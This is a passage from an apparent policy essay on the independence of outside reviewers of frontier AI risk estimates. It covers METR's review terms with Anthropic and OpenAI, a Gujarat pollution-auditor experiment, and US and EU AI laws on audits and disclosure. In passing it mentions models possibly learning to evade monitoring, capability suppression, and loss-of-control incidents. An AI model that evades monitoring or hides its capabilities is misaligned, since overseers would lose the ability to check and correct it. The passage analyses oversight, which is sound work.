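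Making thresholds indicative instead of binding also reduces the temptation to set them high, since crossing one does not automatically delay a release. But it gives developers back some of the discretion that fixing thresholds in advance was meant to remove. A developer whose model crosses a threshold can still decide that the result doesn't count, although it then has to do so publicly.

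## Outside review and legal duties

A developer can adopt all of these practices and still apply them badly, so someone else has to check. An outside reviewer can correct a biased estimate only if it can see the evidence behind the estimate and publish its disagreement. It also has to be independent enough to disagree, which depends on who chooses it, pays it and decides whether it gets access again.

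### The terms METR accepted

METR has disclosed the terms of several of its reviews. The review in which METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 took place under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it had. Anthropic made no redactions. It also had a general right to veto publication, which METR said was because the review process was still a pilot. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

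A veto can mislead readers even if the developer never asks reviewers to change anything. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, four of them critical, and developers block half of the critical ones. Readers then see two critical reviews out of eight, so the critical share falls from 40% to 25%. Anthropic let a critical review appear. It also let METR say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use quietly, because people would have noticed if no review had followed.

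METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March, a draft review in mid-April and two finished versions on 27 April. One version assessed the Risk Report as it stood. The other left out one significant and one minor objection because METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. An appendix describes both objections. However, in the second version METR rated Anthropic's presentation of its evidence as sufficient based on corrections that Anthropic had not yet made.

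The review also came too late to affect the release. METR officially began it on 6 March, about four weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and took more than seven weeks to finish.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential information, and their review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

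OpenAI gave METR a good deal of access for that evaluation, including to the model's raw written reasoning. Some facts still have to come from the developer. When METR evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a list of OpenAI statements it had relied on but not verified. According to METR, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. The estimate could be too low even if all these statements were true, because OpenAI might not have looked hard enough for better techniques.

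Outside reviewers make discretionary choices too. METR looked through failed attempts by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure" because it had checked only the failures, and it kept the lower figure as its main estimate.

Reviews also cost money. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Free credits probably give a reviewer less incentive to favor the developer than a fee would, since they can't be used to pay salaries. But a reviewer that could not have afforded the work without them will need the developer's goodwill for the next investigation.

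### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much auditors' pay and selection matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. As safeguards, auditors must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify a firm that files false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements they reported.

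Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years.

| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
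| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect when estimators know what answer they need. The experimental system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

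About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the experimental group. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the experimental one, so the false reports can't be explained by a few dishonest firms that the experiment happened to exclude. Changing auditors' incentives in Gujarat was enough to make their reports much more accurate, although earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

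Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Raising auditors' pay achieves little without checks, since a factory can still pay the auditor on the side. If factories choose their own auditors, those known for leniency still win business even when someone rechecks the readings.

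### How far this applies to AI

Outside reviewers have a similar conflict of interest. Even a reviewer that charges nothing depends on the developer for access, and the developer can invite someone else next time. Paying reviewers from a central fund and having an outside body assign them would remove that pressure.

A reviewer's work is harder to check in AI than in a factory, where an engineer can return and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second team could rerun a developer's test and notice if the developer had allowed too few attempts or scored the answers too strictly. But the rerun would check only the score on the proxy. It could not measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon, so nobody could pay reviewers for accuracy on that question. Paying them to agree with a second reviewer would tempt each to report what they expected the other to say.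 Plosser and Santos anticipated the same problem when regulators compare banks.

Random assignment also needs enough reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models for any one danger, and some developers may have only one suitable reviewer.

The Gujarat auditors were also probably inventing some of their readings, whereas an AI developer's estimate can be biased even when everyone is honest. Paying auditors independently removes a motive for bias, but it does not correct a poor proxy or an unsuitable statistical test. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

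### Publishing estimates and following a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The state does not set capability thresholds, but according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they set and assess their own.

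When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. These requirements do not oblige it to state how many attempts the model had, what score would have changed the verdict, or which adjustments it made after seeing the results.

A developer can make uplift look small by discounting dangerous information that a rival's model already provides. The law restricts this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

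If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder for the developer to change a threshold unnoticed, but no one has to approve the justification.

The duty to follow the framework turns a company's own promises into legal obligations. It also gives the company a reason to promise less, or to write vaguely. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence depended partly on an ambiguous clause that the company had written. A developer with a precise and demanding framework is easier to catch in a violation than one with a loose framework, even if the first developer has better safeguards.

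SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This exception would not protect someone who publishes an estimate they do not believe. People engaged in motivated reasoning usually act in good faith, so a case against them would depend on whether the estimate was reasonable. A developer that had chosen one of several defensible scoring rules would have a strong defence. If it had kept an adjustment log, a court could see from it that every choice had lowered the score. That would help investigators, but it might discourage developers from keeping a log.

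The law is weaker than its sponsors first proposed. Legislators removed a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The lower maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The same amendments removed assessments of models in internal use from public disclosure. Large developers must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. This limits outside checks on estimates of how well models can automate AI research, because a developer can use a model for that work without releasing it.

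Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which could provide some of the feedback that capability estimates lack. If a developer judges that a model cannot operate alone for long and the model then operates alone for longer, the incident is direct evidence against the judgement. But the law covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in triggered no duty to disclose, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, although OpenAI disclosed it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents of this kind.

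New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to adopt a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further on testing. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, using state-of-the-art methods that include adversarial testing. Article 92 allows the European Commission to demand access to such a model and either evaluate it itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Because the Commission would choose the experts, Article 92 is closer to the Gujarat experiment than any of the American laws.

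The EU's code of practice, published in 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act, also calls for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

### Who must admit an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in January 2028. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Also from January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

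According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By this account, the developer still hires the auditor. The ban may stop the auditor from owning shares in the company, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

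California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 directs a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. The criteria must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

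The Gujarat experiment suggests that this rule is too narrow. A company doesn't need to write a favourable verdict into the contract if it can choose a lenient reviewer. An early draft of SB 813 would have made the problem worse by giving developers of certified models a presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but does not have to treat it as conclusive.

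AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. People will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. CalMatters' summary of the final law, *AB 1405* (2026), instead lists a ban on seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit, and a general ban on relationships that would impair independence.

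| State law | Role of outside reviewers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No annual audit | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates qualified reviewers, but hiring one is voluntary | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Audits from January 2028 |
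| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register | January 2029 |

### Audits of procedure

An audit can confirm that a developer followed its own rules without showing that its estimate was right. Carahsoft describes the Illinois audits as testing compliance with the developer's own framework. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Under either standard, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6 and considered their answers. The auditor might never ask whether following up only the yes answers had biased the result, the kind of question METR asked.

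Compliance audits can still catch some problems. An auditor of OpenAI's framework would have had to decide whether the clause on long-range autonomy applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI would not have been the only judge with access to the evidence. Auditors could also check when a developer set a threshold, whether it ran tests that it left out of the system card, and how often it repeated tests after high and low scores. An auditor can answer these questions from records, even without being able to measure the danger itself.

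### Too few reviewers

METR did not review the sections of Anthropic's Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. It also did not examine in depth whether automation would become dangerous sooner in AI research than in other fields, because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A legal duty to hire an auditor does not increase the number of people who can judge a virology protocol, and a developer facing a deadline may hire whoever is available.

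The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly for this reason. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, it argued that objective standards for judging AI auditors do not yet exist, and that a register without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". This is a good reason to develop standards before relying on audits, and the delayed start dates leave some time to do so. It is a weaker reason to oppose a register, which at least lets the public see who offers audits and report bad auditors.

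Much of the missing expertise is inside the AI companies. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that advise on standards. These engineers know where tests go wrong, but they work for companies that auditors may later assess under those standards. Competition between the companies offers some protection against this conflict of interest, though all the companies would benefit from standards that are easy to meet.

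### Secrets and embedded reviewers

A reviewer may need the material that a developer has most reason to protect, such as a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. The reviewer could pass it on, or someone could steal it from them. METR accepts that developers may reasonably check outside reports for sensitive technical details. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators could later examine what was withheld from the public.

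The risk is smaller if the reviewer works inside the company, because the evidence never has to leave. Embedded evaluators can also see things that a test before release cannot reveal. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that later models might appear better behaved only because they had learned to evade monitoring, and wrote that checking this would require deep access to internal systems. METR's 11-week investigation of research speed at Anthropic came close to embedded review. Its terms were better than those of the February review because METR could disclose which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

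Working inside a company can also make a reviewer less independent, because the reviewer spends months among the people it is assessing and the company can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. A contract could reduce this pressure by fixing the length of access in advance and limiting the company's control over publication to specific redactions. Public funding would also help. Illinois already plans to charge developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering its AI law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A state could collect money for reviewers in the same way and assign them itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.
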